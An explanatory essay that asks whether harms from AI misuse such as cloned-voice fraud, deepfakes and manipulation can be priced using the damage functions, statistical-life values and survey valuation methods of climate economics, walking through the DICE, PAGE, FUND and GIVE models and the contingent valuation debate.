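# Can the harms of AI misuse be priced the way climate economics prices lives and nature?

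## Damage functions and the idea of a single measure of loss

Climate change lowers output, kills people and drives species to extinction, and a government deciding how far to cut emissions has to weigh these losses against the cost of the cuts. Economists who advise on the decision convert each loss into money, or more exactly into the fall in consumption that would hurt people as much. The misuse of AI also causes many kinds of loss, including stolen savings, fake sexual images of real people, deaths, and votes swayed by forged recordings. Climate economists have put deaths and lost species in a single unit since at least the 1990s, so their method is the natural place to start in asking whether the same can be done for the harms of AI misuse.

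Climate economists' main tool is the integrated assessment model, which links the economy to the climate to compare the cost of cutting emissions with the damage avoided. *Challenges and innovations in the economic evaluation of the risks of climate change* (Rising, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) names DICE, PAGE and FUND as especially influential. Each contains a damage function, a formula that gives the loss, usually as a share of output or consumption, for each level of a hazard such as warming. In DICE, 3°C of warming reduces output by about 2.1% and 6°C by about 8.5%, according to *From biophysical to economic impacts of climate change* (Piontek, Drouet and colleagues). To estimate the social cost of carbon, an analyst runs a model twice, the second time with one more tonne of carbon dioxide, and calculates the money value of the extra damage. This figure is net of any benefits of warming,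 as the US National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* makes clear. *Current Understanding of Economic Consequences of Climate Change* (Rising, 2024) gives $190 a tonne as the closest to a consensus estimate.

### What the money stands for

In this literature, welfare is how well off a person is by their own preferences. It rises with consumption, the goods and services people buy, but also depends on things nobody buys. Piontek and colleagues divide climate losses the same way. Lost income, scarcer or poorer goods and wrecked buildings are market losses. When drought ruins part of a wheat harvest, for example, the loss can be valued at the price of wheat. Illness, death, damaged ecosystems and people's distress at an extinction are non-market losses, because no one buys or sells what is lost.

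To value a non-market loss, economists estimate what people would pay for the thing if they could buy it. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to avoid a loss or get a benefit. For example, a householder might pay up to $60 a year to keep the local river clean. Willingness to accept is the least a person would take as compensation for a loss. The same householder might want $200 a year to let the river become polluted. Unlike willingness to pay, willingness to accept is not capped by a person's income.

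The value of a statistical life is people's willingness to pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. The name misleads people, because the figure is not a price that anyone has put on their own certain death. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

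Non-use value is the worth of a thing to people who will never use or see it. A retired teacher in Kansas who would give $15 to help the snow leopard survive, but has no plans to visit Central Asia, places a non-use value on the animal. Modellers rely heavily on such values for ecosystems and usually get them from surveys that ask people what they would pay. The National Academies' *Damages Module* (2017), a chapter of the same study, accepts the practice but cautions that such estimates rest on assumptions "fundamentally different" from those behind market prices, so modellers should show how much of any total comes from these estimates.

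### From a hazard to a total

Valuation comes late in the process. The National Academies distinguish a climate *impact*, a physical or social effect such as a number of deaths, from a climate *damage*, the monetary value of that impact's effect on welfare. Rising describes the route from impact to damage as a chain, which has five steps if the final addition is included. The same five steps can be applied to a scam that uses a cloned voice.

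| Step | What the analyst needs | Deaths from heat | Cloned-voice scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hazard | The amount of the harmful cause | Days above 90°F | Scam calls that use a cloned voice |
| 2. Exposure | Who meets the cause | People in the hot region, by age | People who pick up such a call |
| 3. Effect | The dose-response relation: how much harm follows from each amount of exposure | Extra deaths per hot day | Share of calls that succeed, and what follows for the victim |
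| 4. Valuation | The worth of each unit of effect | Value of a statistical life | The money sent, plus a sum for the distress |
| 5. Addition | A rule for adding over people and time | Deaths across countries and decades | Losses across victims and years |

Rising and colleagues point out that each conversion multiplies the uncertainty. The third step is easy to underrate because dose-response relations often change, even though they look like constants of nature. Barreca and colleagues, cited by the National Academies, estimate that days above 90°F caused about 600 early deaths a year in the United States between 1960 and 2004, but would have caused about 3,600 if people had stayed as vulnerable as they were before 1960. The spread of air conditioning explains much of the difference.

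People may adapt to cloned voices too, by hanging up and ringing back, but the clones are also becoming more convincing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes one experiment in which listeners mistook a voice clone for the real speaker 80% of the time. Warning labels have so far helped little with fake video, raising the share of AI-generated videos that people recognised from 10.7% to 21.6%. A dose-response relation that an analyst measured two years ago may already overstate or understate the harm.

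Researchers on AI risk have begun to build similar chains. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply how often someone sets off a harmful sequence of events by the probability that the sequence runs to its end and the amount of harm that results. They have tested the method mainly on cyberattacks, measuring harm in dollars. They intend it to work for harmful manipulation too, but do not claim that it works for diffuse risks that depend on effects cascading over time, such as disruption of the labour market. Slow damage to public trust seems to be another risk of this kind.

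Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use much the same product in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, and they also take expected harm as the common measure for misuse. But they count cyber harm in dollars and biological harm in casualties. They chose not to convert casualties into dollars with a value of a statistical life, because that would add a number that people could contest, so their biological chain stops after the third step. This choice is reasonable for setting a separate safety threshold for each danger, but it is less helpful to a finance ministry that has to decide which of the two to spend money on.

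Pricing a harm can fail at any of the five steps, and the following sections name the step in each case. Pricing fraud can fail at the first step because embarrassed victims do not report it, so most of what researchers know comes from incident databases and little comes from surveys of whole populations. Other harms have effects that are easy to describe but that no one has valued. A harm is unpriced when an official analysis names it but gives it no money value. Officials can still reason about an unpriced harm through break-even analysis, which calculates how large an unknown benefit must be for a policy to cover its cost. If a rule costs $50 million and prevents $30 million of fraud each year, its unpriced benefits must be worth at least $20 million a year.

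### The consumption equivalent

If the first three steps succeed, the analyst knows how much some non-market good has shrunk. Welfare has no natural unit, so Piontek and colleagues explain that economists usually report the cut in consumption that would lower a person's welfare as much as that loss does. This is called the consumption equivalent or, more technically, the Hicksian equivalent variation, after the economist John Hicks.

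A small example shows where the number comes from. Let a person's welfare be

W = ln c + 0.1 ln q

where c is consumption, at $40,000 a year, and q is the quantity of a non-market good such as clean air. The logarithm builds in the usual assumption that each further dollar adds less to welfare than the one before. The 0.1 fixes how much the person cares about q: losing 1% of q hurts about as much as losing 0.1% of consumption. In practice an economist would have to estimate that weight, most likely from what people are willing to pay.

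Now q falls by 10%. Welfare changes by

0.1 × ln 0.9 = −0.01054

which tells nobody anything on its own. So the economist looks for the share x of consumption that the person could lose, with q untouched, and end up equally badly off:

ln(1 − x) = 0.1 × ln 0.9

1 − x = 0.9^0.1 = 0.9895

x ≈ 1.05%

On $40,000 that comes to about $419. It is also the person's willingness to pay to prevent the loss, since paying $419 and keeping q leaves welfare where the loss would have left it. Willingness to accept is slightly higher, because consumption must rise by 1.06%, or about $424, to restore welfare after q falls. For a loss this small, the two measures hardly differ.

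The derivation is sound, but it depends on several assumptions that matter a good deal for AI, though climate economists seldom have to defend them when valuing a harvest.

One assumption is that preferences stay fixed, so the weight of 0.1 is the same before and after the loss. But a harm might also make the person care half as much about q, which would lower the weight to 0.05. The same 10% fall would then be worth about $210 under the new preferences and $419 under the old ones, and the formula gives no basis for choosing between them.

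The calculation also needs a q that someone can measure on a scale where "10% less" has a definite meaning. Clean air meets this condition. Suppose instead that q is trust, and that researchers measure it by asking people to choose a number from 1 to 5. The average falls from 4 to 3.6, which is 10%, and the price is $419. If the researchers had numbered the five answers from 0 to 4, the same responses would have shown a fall from 3 to 2.6, which is 13%, and the price would be $568.

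The formula also assumes that money can make up for the loss. For any partial fall in q, some amount of extra consumption restores the person's welfare. The National Academies acknowledge that putting a non-market effect into money treats it as something that market goods can replace. How readily they can replace it is a matter of degree, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. In the example, it equals one. A more radical objection is that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures them. If trust and consumption were incommensurable, no value of x would solve the equation.

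The example also bears on the fifth step. The loss is 1.05% of consumption at any income, so a person who lives on $10,000 a year loses $105 by this measure, a quarter of the richer person's figure, for the same fall in welfare. Adding up the dollar losses therefore gives the richer person four times the weight. Some economists correct for this with an equity weight, which counts a dollar lost by a poor person for more than a dollar lost by a rich one.

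### What one cloned voice can damage

AI misuse means a person or an organisation using an AI system in a way that harms others or the user. This definition is wider than the one in Anterola and colleagues, who have in mind a system that helps a human attacker with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. It also covers fraud using AI and companies whose AI products harm their users.

In an invented case that resembles many real ones, a stranger uses a video a boy has posted to clone his voice, then phones the boy's seventy-year-old grandmother. Posing as the boy, the stranger says he has had an accident and needs $8,000 for a lawyer within the hour, and tells her to keep it from his parents. She sends the money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records incidents like this, and others in which company executives authorised transfers of millions.

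The $8,000 is a market loss, and the sleepless weeks afterwards are a non-market loss. Both are fairly easy to understand, but the call also had other effects.

The stranger manipulated her. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's capacity to reason about a choice. The false voice gave her a false premise, and the deadline and the secrecy kept her from checking it. If a clerk at her bank had rung first, told her how these scams work and talked her out of paying, the clerk would have influenced her just as strongly, but through rational persuasion, which offers honest reasons that a person can weigh and accept. Researchers disagree about exactly where to draw the line between the two. Manipulation can also happen without financial loss. If the bank had stopped the transfer, she would have lost no money, but the stranger would still have manipulated her.

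Her autonomy is her ability and standing to run her own life by her own reasons. She has or lacks it over time, whereas manipulation is something one party does to another on a particular occasion. The call took one decision away from her, and many ethicists would count that as a harm in itself. She loses more autonomy if her children respond by taking over her bank account, or if she stops trusting her own judgement and asks permission for everything. Autonomy can also shrink without a deceiver. Some AI companions, chatbots that people use for company, foster psychological dependence because their developers tuned them to hold users' attention.

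The last item is epistemic trust, which is well-founded reliance on other people, institutions and records as sources of knowledge. A familiar voice on the telephone used to be good evidence of who was calling. Cheap voice cloning weakens that evidence for everyone, including people no scammer has ever called. The woman's neighbour can go on believing voices, although his trust is no longer well founded, or he can stop and lose a source of knowledge he once used without effort. He is worse off either way, but his loss will not appear in any police report.

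The harms differ in who bears them. Fraud, blackmail, fake sexual images and the manipulation of a particular choice each have an identifiable victim, and a loss of autonomy usually does too. For these, an analyst can try to value the harm to each person and add up the results. Damage to epistemic trust builds up across a society, a little with each fake, and much of it falls on people who were never targets. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws a similar contrast in timing. Its experts judge that criminal misuse and damage to the integrity of information have already done tangible harm, while the effects on how people think and on social structures are still accumulating. But Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), drawing on a collection of more than 1,500 incidents and issues in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic,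 and Automation Harms*, warn that direct and indirect effects, and tangible and intangible ones, are harder to separate than they first appear.

Deceiving a voter with a fake harms her whatever the result of the election, and it can also harm the public. Her single vote almost certainly changed nothing, so an analyst who values the political effect one voter at a time will get a figure close to zero for each. But ten thousand such votes in a close race can decide who governs everyone, including the people who saw through the fake.

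## How climate models price deaths, species and ecosystems

Climate modellers disagree about where deaths and extinct species belong in their formulas. DICE uses a single curve for all losses. PAGE has a separate term for non-economic losses, and FUND has separate formulas for deaths, wetlands and species. One of the newer models behind the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate has a detailed function for deaths but none for species.

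### One curve for every loss

In the current version of DICE, which Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) set out in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, the damage function is

Ω = ψ₁T + ψ₂T²

where T is the warming since 1765 in degrees Celsius and Ω is the share of world output lost. Barrage and Nordhaus put the loss at 3.1% for 3°C and 7.0% for 4.5°C. A pure square fits both figures: ψ₂ is then 0.031/9, or 0.00344, and 0.00344 × 4.5² gives 7.0%. The model subtracts this share from what the economy would otherwise have produced. Every loss inside Ω, whether of wheat or of wildlife, therefore ends up as less output to consume or invest.

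The 3.1% has three parts. Published damage studies account for 1.6 percentage points, and a study of tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly, adds 1.0. The last 0.5 is the modellers' judgement of what the studies miss. Barrage and Nordhaus say these studies generally omit biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest. Any value DICE includes for species extinction is therefore mostly in that last 0.5 points, where it can't be separated from the value of the other omitted harms.

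In *Climate Impacts on Natural Capital*, a review of how climate models treat nature, Bastien-Olvera and Moore write that many of the studies behind an earlier DICE damage curve simply relate GDP to temperature. GDP does not fall when a species dies out, and a human death lowers it only through the lost work.

In an older version of DICE, the guess behind the value of ecosystems was at least explicit. Brooks and Newbold (2013), in *Ecosystem damages in integrated assessment models of climate change*, a working paper from the Environmental Protection Agency's economics centre, quote the method that Nordhaus and Boyer used in 2000 and themselves called speculative. Nordhaus and Boyer assumed that the climate-sensitive settlements and ecosystems of the United States were worth 10% of a year's national output, and that people would pay 1% of that value each year to prevent the disruption from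 2.5°C of warming. That comes to 0.1% of output. The total loss at 2.5°C in the 2007 version was 1.74% of output, so settlements and ecosystems together made up 5.7% of the damage.

### A separate term with unknown contents

PAGE looks more promising for anyone who wants to find the non-market losses. In outline, its loss for each of eight world regions is

loss = market(T − T₀) + non-market(T − T₀) + p × discontinuity

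where T₀ is a tolerable amount of warming below which no damage occurs, and p is the chance of a large, abrupt change. In the version that Brooks and Newbold reviewed, such a change costs a region 5% to 10% of its GDP. Deaths and damaged ecosystems belong in the second term. But the model's documentation does not break that term down, so Brooks and Newbold could not work out how much of it was for ecosystems. An ecologist with a better estimate of extinctions would have nowhere to put it without recalibrating everything else.

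The National Academies found that PAGE's modellers calibrated both the economic and the non-economic term in the 2009 version to a 2006 review of four older models, which included DICE, FUND and an earlier PAGE. The 2010 version of DICE drew on a survey of damage studies, some of which reported results from earlier versions of these same models. Agreement between PAGE and DICE is therefore weak evidence that either is right. FUND's results, however, are much lower. Given the same climate and economy, DICE and PAGE produce about four times FUND's annual damage in 2100.

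### From warming to a count of extinct species

FUND is the only one of the three with an explicit formula for each kind of ecological loss. Its modellers first calculate deaths from diarrhoea, insect-borne disease and heart and lung illness as numbers of people, and then value them. For wetlands that the rising sea drowns, they use a pooled analysis of studies of what wetlands do for people. For species they use two formulas, one for the number that survive and one for the money. The first is

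Bₜ₊₁ = Bₜ × (1 − θ − φΔT²)

where B is the number of species on Earth, 14 million in the year 2000. θ is the share that dies out each year for reasons other than climate, ΔT is the warming in that one year, and φ fixes how strongly extinctions respond to it. FUND's modellers set θ at 0.003 and φ at 1.6, and described both as expert guesses.

Brooks and Newbold tried to replace the guesses with evidence. They lowered θ to 0.001, in line with published estimates of current extinction rates. For φ they used two studies by ecologists, each with three scenarios for the share of species, L, that H years of steady warming would doom. Rearranging the formula gives

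φ = (1 − θ) × [1 − (1 − L)^(1/H)] / ΔT²

In one scenario, 50 years of warming at 0.025°C a year commits 18% of species to extinction. Since 0.82^(1/50) is 0.99604, the annual loss is 0.00396, and φ is 0.999 × 0.00396 / 0.000625, or 6.33. The other five scenarios give values from 0.040 to 3.79, so the highest of the six is about 160 times the lowest. With the value that best fits all six, 1.21, climate change causes about a quarter fewer extinctions over 150 years than with FUND's original numbers.

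The middle value, 0.025°C a year, looks reasonable beside later work. With it, the recalibrated formula removes 8.7% of species by the time the world has warmed by 3°C. Bastien-Olvera and Moore cite a 2015 review of 131 studies, which found that on average 8.5% of species are at risk of extinction at 3°C and 5.2% at 2°C. The match is looser than it looks, because species at risk may not go extinct. Most of those studies also ignore how species depend on one another, so Bastien-Olvera and Moore think the true risk could be substantially higher.

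The formula also, oddly, squares each year's warming, so 3°C of warming over 60 years would remove about 17% of species, nearly twice as many as the same warming over 120 years.

### From extinct species to dollars

FUND's second formula gives the yearly damage per person:

d = G(y) × (ΔT/τ)/(1 + ΔT/τ) × [1 + σ(B₀ − B)/B]

Here G(y) is a sum of money that rises with income y and equals $50 at an income of about $24,400. B₀ is the original number of species, τ is 0.025°C and σ is 0.05. The $50 is a 1993 estimate of what people in rich countries would pay to preserve nature. Richard Tol, the economist who first developed FUND, defended using this estimate by citing the "warm glow" effect, in which people pay for the satisfaction of helping a vaguely described good cause, so the sum depends little on how much nature changes.

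The value FUND puts on lost biodiversity depends mainly on how much the temperature rises each year, and very little on how many species have died out. In a year with 0.025°C of warming, a person on $24,400 loses $25 even if no species has died out. If half the world's species have died out, the loss is only 5% higher, at $26.25. If warming stops while species go on disappearing, the loss is zero. Brooks and Newbold point out both oddities, and say they could not find a basis for FUND's formula in any account of people's welfare.

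Brooks and Newbold put a welfare function in its place, similar to the one used above to explain the consumption equivalent. With their assumption about how fast extra income loses its value, a household's welfare in a given year is −1/y + β ln B. The amount w that it would pay that year to keep the number of species at B, instead of letting it fall to B′, then solves

1/(y − w) = 1/y + β ln(B/B′)

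The result depends heavily on β, the weight that households give to species, which has to come from surveys. Kramer and Mercer asked American households what one-time payment they would make to protect another 5% of the world's tropical rainforest. The average was $33 or $48 in 2010 dollars, depending on the statistical method.

But those households had put a value on forest, and the formula requires a value for species. To convert one into the other, Brooks and Newbold admit that they had to "peer into the heads of the respondents". They assumed that the respondents believed half of all land species live in rainforests, that 0.9% of the forest disappears each year, and that species decline with habitat along a standard curve. On those assumptions, the extra protection would leave the world with 0.74% more species after a century.

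Their other source was Richardson and Loomis's analysis of 31 surveys about particular animals. Households would pay between $22, for a fish called the Arctic grayling, and $380, for the bald eagle. To use these figures, Brooks and Newbold had to guess where the two animals rank among all the species that people value. Depending on the guess, a household would pay a one-off sum of between $74 and $1,600 to prevent a 5% fall in the number of species. The rainforest survey implies $190 to $270, which is inside that range, but the range is so wide that this is modest support.

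Their best-fitting β is 9.5 × 10⁻⁸. At that value, a household with an income of $30,000 would pay about $9 a year to avoid losing a tenth of all species.

### From one country's households to the world

Economists have surveyed people about extinction in only a few countries, so they adjust the values from those surveys to apply them elsewhere, a method called benefit transfer. They usually adjust for income, using an income elasticity, which is the percentage by which willingness to pay rises when income rises by 1%.

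In the Brooks and Newbold formula, the elasticity is close to 2, so a household on $60,000 would pay $36 a year for the same species, four times as much as one on $30,000. Navrud and Strand, in *Valuing Global Public Goods*, report 0.5 to 0.8 across European countries, and Brooks and Newbold acknowledge other research that puts the figure below one. If households in a country with an average income of $50,000 would pay $100 a year, those in a country with an average of $5,000 would pay $32 at an elasticity of 0.5, $16 at 0.8 and $1 at 2. The elasticity also determines how fast the value grows as the world gets richer, which is why damage in the Brooks and Newbold version starts below FUND's and ends far above it.

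Kaushal and Navrud (2023), in *Accounting for Biodiversity Costs from Climate Change in Integrated Assessment Models*, took their values from a Delphi survey, which collects expert judgements, usually over several rounds. *A Delphi Exercise as a Tool in Amazon Rainforest Valuation* describes how more than 200 environmental valuation specialists from 36 countries predicted what value households in their own countries would place on the rainforest if asked.

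The questionnaire, reproduced in the appendix to *Accounting for Biodiversity Costs*, described two plans for the Amazon. Without a plan, 30% of the forest would disappear by 2050 and 105 of its 442 known mammal species would face a high risk of extinction. The more ambitious plan would save all the forest and all the species. Every household would pay a yearly tax for it, with no end date, and the plan would go ahead only if most households in rich countries approved.

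The experts predicted average payments of $4 to $36 a year in twelve Asian countries, and close to $100 in Canada, Germany and Norway. Navrud and Strand give about €28 for Europe as a whole. At that rate, 200 million households would pay €5.6 billion a year. Modellers add such sums over countries and years to estimate the world's biodiversity damage. The total is far from anyone's actual preferences, because it consists of experts' guesses about answers to a question about the Amazon, which modellers then apply to extinctions everywhere.

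In their 2018 working paper, *Global Biodiversity Costs of Climate Change*, Kaushal and Navrud put the new values into FUND and found that the social cost of carbon could be more than seven times the model's original figure, depending on the discount rate (how much less a future loss counts than a present one) and on how much more a dollar counts in a poor region. They also found that FUND had predicted too many extinctions, but in the version published in 2023 they concluded that it predicted too few. Their main conclusion, that leaving species out could greatly understate the cost of carbon, stayed the same.

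*Accounting for Biodiversity Loss Raises the Social Cost of CO2* (2024), a working paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, estimates a much smaller effect. It puts the non-use value of the species lost at $8 per tonne of carbon dioxide, about 4% of the $190 that Rising gives as the nearest thing to a consensus. So the same kind of loss is worth almost nothing in the original FUND, a few per cent of the total in one recent estimate and several times everything else combined in another. Each estimate is derived through explicit steps, which make the disagreement easier to trace but have done little to settle it.

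### Deaths with a function of their own

Climate models have made more progress on pricing deaths. In 2017 the National Academies found that none of the three models fully met their standards for scientific basis, treatment of uncertainty and transparency. Much of the research behind the models' damage functions dated from the 1990s and early 2000s. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022) presented GIVE in response, and it became one of the models behind the Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate. GIVE has four separate damage functions, covering farming, energy use, sea-level rise, and deaths from heat and cold.

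A damage function for deaths multiplies four things, in outline:

damage = people × death rate × extra risk at temperature T × value of a statistical life

In an invented country of 50 million people, 8 in every 1,000 die each year, or 400,000 in all. If warming raises the risk of death by 1%, 4,000 more people die each year. At $5 million for each statistical life, the damage is $20 billion a year. An analyst can check each of the four numbers separately and replace one without changing the others, which nobody could do with PAGE. The value of a statistical life is the most contested of the four, because modellers usually let it vary with a country's income.

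Deaths account for $90 of GIVE's $185 a tonne, and farming for $84. Sea-level rise adds only $2, partly because the model assumes that coastal regions adapt in the best possible way. The range for deaths, $39 to $165, is narrower than the range for farming, −$23 (a net benefit) to $263, even though crops have a market price and deaths do not. Both ranges may be too narrow, because they cover only the uncertainties that the underlying studies had quantified. Still, a loss can be hard to estimate even when it has a market price. Nobody is sure how heat and extra carbon dioxide will affect the wheat harvest, for example, whereas researchers have long records of temperature and mortality from which to estimate deaths.

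There is no fifth function for species or ecosystems, so GIVE values them at zero.

### What is still missing, and how far the totals spread

Economists call such gaps "omitted damages" and have published lists of them. Rising and colleagues cite a search that found evidence for 467 ways climate hazards have recently affected people's health, food, water, economies, infrastructure and security. Modellers have at least partly quantified some of these, including effects on farming, energy use, crime and deaths, and damage from storms. They have done much less on other non-market losses, or on conflict, famine and poverty, where the damage depends on how whole societies respond. The reasons are mostly practical: missing data, uncertain forecasts for particular places and indirect effects that are hard to disentangle.

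The social cost of carbon long left out ocean losses, even though the National Academies and the Environmental Protection Agency had both called for marine ecosystems to be included, according to Eos' *With the ocean included the social cost of carbon doubles*. A team led by Bernardo Bastien-Olvera first put money values on these losses in January 2026, raising the figure from $51 to $97.20 a tonne, according to The Invading Sea, a Florida news site. Bastien-Olvera said in a Scripps Oceanography announcement that "if we don't put a price tag on the harm", decision makers will not see it.

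Estimates of the total cost of a tonne of CO2 now vary enormously. Researchers at UC Davis collected 1,800 estimates from two decades of academic papers and found an average of $132. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus*, published in September 2025, gives values from $26 to $1,800 a tonne, depending on the damage function, the discount rate and the path of future warming. Replacing Nordhaus's damage function with one by Howard and Sterner slightly more than triples the figure. The discount rate matters even more. If warming levels off at 2°C, the Howard and Sterner function gives $93 at the high discount rate and $1,200 at the low one.

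Rennert and colleagues made a similar comparison, moving step by step from an older DICE estimate of $44 to their own estimate of $185. The lower discount rate accounted for $105 of the increase and the new damage functions for only $21. Much of the spread in the social cost of carbon therefore comes from the fifth step, adding losses over time, and is weak evidence about whether economists can price a death or a species.

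The third step, from exposure to effect, can also go wrong, even when everything in it already has a price. In *The economic commitment of climate change*, published in Nature in April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz used data on past weather and economic output to estimate that climate change would leave world income about 19% lower by mid-century than it would otherwise be. A network of central banks built the result into the scenarios that banks use to test their exposure to climate risk.

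Nature retracted the paper behind this estimate in December 2025. Other economists had found that the estimate depended heavily on faulty figures for Uzbekistan in the late 1990s. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss for 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%. When Kotz and his co-authors corrected the data and the method, their likely range for mid-century widened from 11–29% to 6–31%.

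The paper measured only output, the easiest loss to express in money, and used no survey values or value of a statistical life. Its error was in the relation it estimated between weather and output. An analyst who worries only about how to value a harm can miss a larger error in the estimate of its size. Critics could find this error because temperature and output are public records, and anyone can drop one country and repeat the analysis.

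### The curve at high temperatures

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made the best-known criticism of the damage functions, which is that they have little basis in theory or evidence, especially at high warming. Rising and colleagues cite his point that modellers often choose parameters so that damage between about 1°C and 3°C matches common wisdom. Above that range, the damage estimate depends on the shape of the curve. The table compares three curves that all match the DICE estimate of 3.1% damage at 3°C.

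| Warming | Loss grows with T² | Loss grows with T³ | Loss grows with T⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 3°C | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 4.5°C | 7.0% | 10.5% | 15.7% |
| 6°C | 12.4% | 24.8% | 49.6% |

At 2°C of warming, the damage curves differ by less than one percentage point, which is too little for any study of the present climate to distinguish them reliably. At 6°C, the predicted loss is an eighth of world output on one curve and half on another.

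In an earlier DICE manual, Nordhaus defended having damages rise smoothly with the square of warming by saying that this was consistent with a 2008 survey of tipping points. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) disputes that defence. DICE now includes a percentage point of loss for tipping points, but this loss follows the same smooth curve. Barrage and Nordhaus concede that their damage function is not well suited to warming above 4°C.

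Modellers have a good argument for including uncertain losses. Leaving a loss out of the total counts it as zero, which is usually a worse estimate than a rough guess. *Accounting for Biodiversity Loss Raises the Social Cost of CO2* makes this point about species, and Kaushal and Navrud argue that models should include scenarios for non-market damage even where knowledge is incomplete.

This reply seems right, since someone who is sure that extinctions matter but unsure whether they add $8 or $80 a tonne should not count them as zero. But it does not justify any particular number. FUND always had a figure above zero for biodiversity, and it barely changed when half the species died. The reply also doesn't help much at 6°C, where nobody knows which curve to use. A rough guess is worth including when the analyst can say which way it is likely to be wrong and readers can remove it to see what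 difference it makes. Readers can remove DICE's half-point adjustment for omitted losses as a whole, but they can't separate out the losses of species.

Despite these faults, climate modellers had two advantages. The first is that the physical hazard is measured in agreed units. Economists who disagree about other parts of a damage function still mean the same thing by 3°C, and a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same whoever emits it. This let Brooks and Newbold fit ecologists' extinction estimates to a formula written by economists. The number of cloned-voice calls might be a similar measure of AI misuse, but there is no agreed unit for the amount of deception in circulation.

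The other advantage is that warming does its damage without first changing the preferences that supply the prices. A rancher who clears a stretch of the Amazon does not thereby change how much a family in Ohio values a jaguar. Tastes do change over a century, though, and children who grow up without coral reefs may miss them less than their grandparents did.

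## Whether a stated price measures the loss

Climate modellers took most of their values for species from surveys that asked people what they would pay. An analyst pricing a fraud victim's distress would probably need surveys too. Economists have argued for more than thirty years about whether such answers measure anything real. Recent studies of Facebook and AI chatbots raise the same question in settings closer to AI misuse.

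### Prices from behaviour, surveys and life satisfaction

Where they can, economists infer a price from what people do. They often use wages to estimate the value of a statistical life. Suppose two building jobs are identical except that one pays $1,000 more a year and carries an extra one-in-10,000 annual risk of death. Workers who take the riskier job are accepting $1,000 for that risk, which makes the value of a statistical life $10 million. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson, 2012) describes similar methods that use the cost of travelling to a fishing site, the extra price of a house in a pleasant place, and what people spend to avoid a nuisance.

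These methods work only if people know roughly what they are choosing. A roofer has some idea of how dangerous roofs are, but a boy who posts a video has little idea how much this raises the chance that someone will clone his voice. Non-use value is even harder to measure, because a person who cares about a distant species may never do anything that shows it.

Economists then turn to surveys. In contingent valuation, researchers describe a change, such as a plan to prevent oil spills, and ask people whether they would pay a given sum for it. In a choice experiment, people choose between options that differ in price and other features, and researchers use many of these choices to calculate how much people would pay for each feature.

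A third method uses data on life satisfaction, so nobody has to name a price. Suppose a study finds that satisfaction on a ten-point scale follows 0.3 × ln(income), and that being defrauded lowers it by 0.03 points for a year. Income would have to rise by 10.5% that year to make up for the fraud, which is about $4,200 for someone on $40,000. But if the true coefficient is 0.15 instead of 0.3, the person would need about $8,900. The accuracy of every price produced this way therefore depends on how well researchers have measured the effect of income on satisfaction.

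### A vote on an oil spill

The best-known contingent valuation study followed the wreck of the tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska in March 1989. The state of Alaska paid for the study, and Carson was one of the researchers. A good survey of this kind, as he describes it, has roughly these steps:

1. Researchers try out the questions on focus groups and in pilot studies, until people who did not finish high school can follow them.
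2. An interviewer explains the problem and a government plan to deal with it. The Exxon Valdez questionnaire ran to 39 pages, plus 14 pages of maps and photographs.
3. The interviewer names a sum that the household would have to pay, usually through a tax, and asks whether the respondent would vote for the plan. The sum varies at random between households.
4. Follow-up questions check whether the respondent believed the description.
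5. Analysts estimate how support falls as the sum rises, work out the average willingness to pay, and multiply it by the number of households.

The researchers estimated that Americans would pay about $3 billion to avoid another such spill, or roughly $30 for each of the country's 100 million households. A separate estimate of the recreation lost in Prince William Sound, where the ship ran aground, was only $4 million. Nearly all the value therefore came from people who had no plans to go there. After seeing the results, Exxon settled for about $3 billion.

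### Whether the answers respond to the size of the loss

Exxon had also paid for research that concluded contingent valuation was unreliable. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency that had to write the rules for oil-spill damages, asked a panel chaired by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to evaluate the method.

*Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) describes a study in which Desvousges and co-authors asked separate groups of people what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. The average was as high for saving 2,000 birds as for saving 20,000 or 200,000. If a household would pay $50 in each case, the value of one bird is one-hundredth as much when 200,000 are saved as when 2,000 are. Critics took this as evidence of the warm-glow effect.

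Carson replies that people had good reason to ignore the number of birds lost. The survey, which they filled in themselves at a shopping mall, described the three losses as "much less than 1%" of the bird population, "less than 1%" and "about 2%". An ecologist might also have thought these losses were much the same. When Michael Hanemann repeated the study with losses of 1% and 10%, people were willing to pay substantially more to prevent the larger one. Carson also found 30 comparisons in which separate groups put different values on larger and smaller versions of a good. In two large surveys with face-to-face interviews, people valued the larger version at almost twice as much as the smaller.

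These results show that people's answers can reflect the size of the good, but not that they change by the right amount, because nobody knows how much more a person ought to pay for the larger good. The bird study is still a useful warning for AI harms. Few people know whether 2,000 fake sexual images a month would be a lot for their country, so their answers may depend on whether the researchers give a number or a percentage.

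People may also overstate what they would pay. Arrow and colleagues describe a Norwegian study in which people said they would pay more to join an environmental organisation than they did when given the chance. In a study of strawberries, the survey method overestimated how many people would buy by as much as 50%. Carson cites a review of experiments in which people in the median study named sums 35% higher when they would not have to pay.

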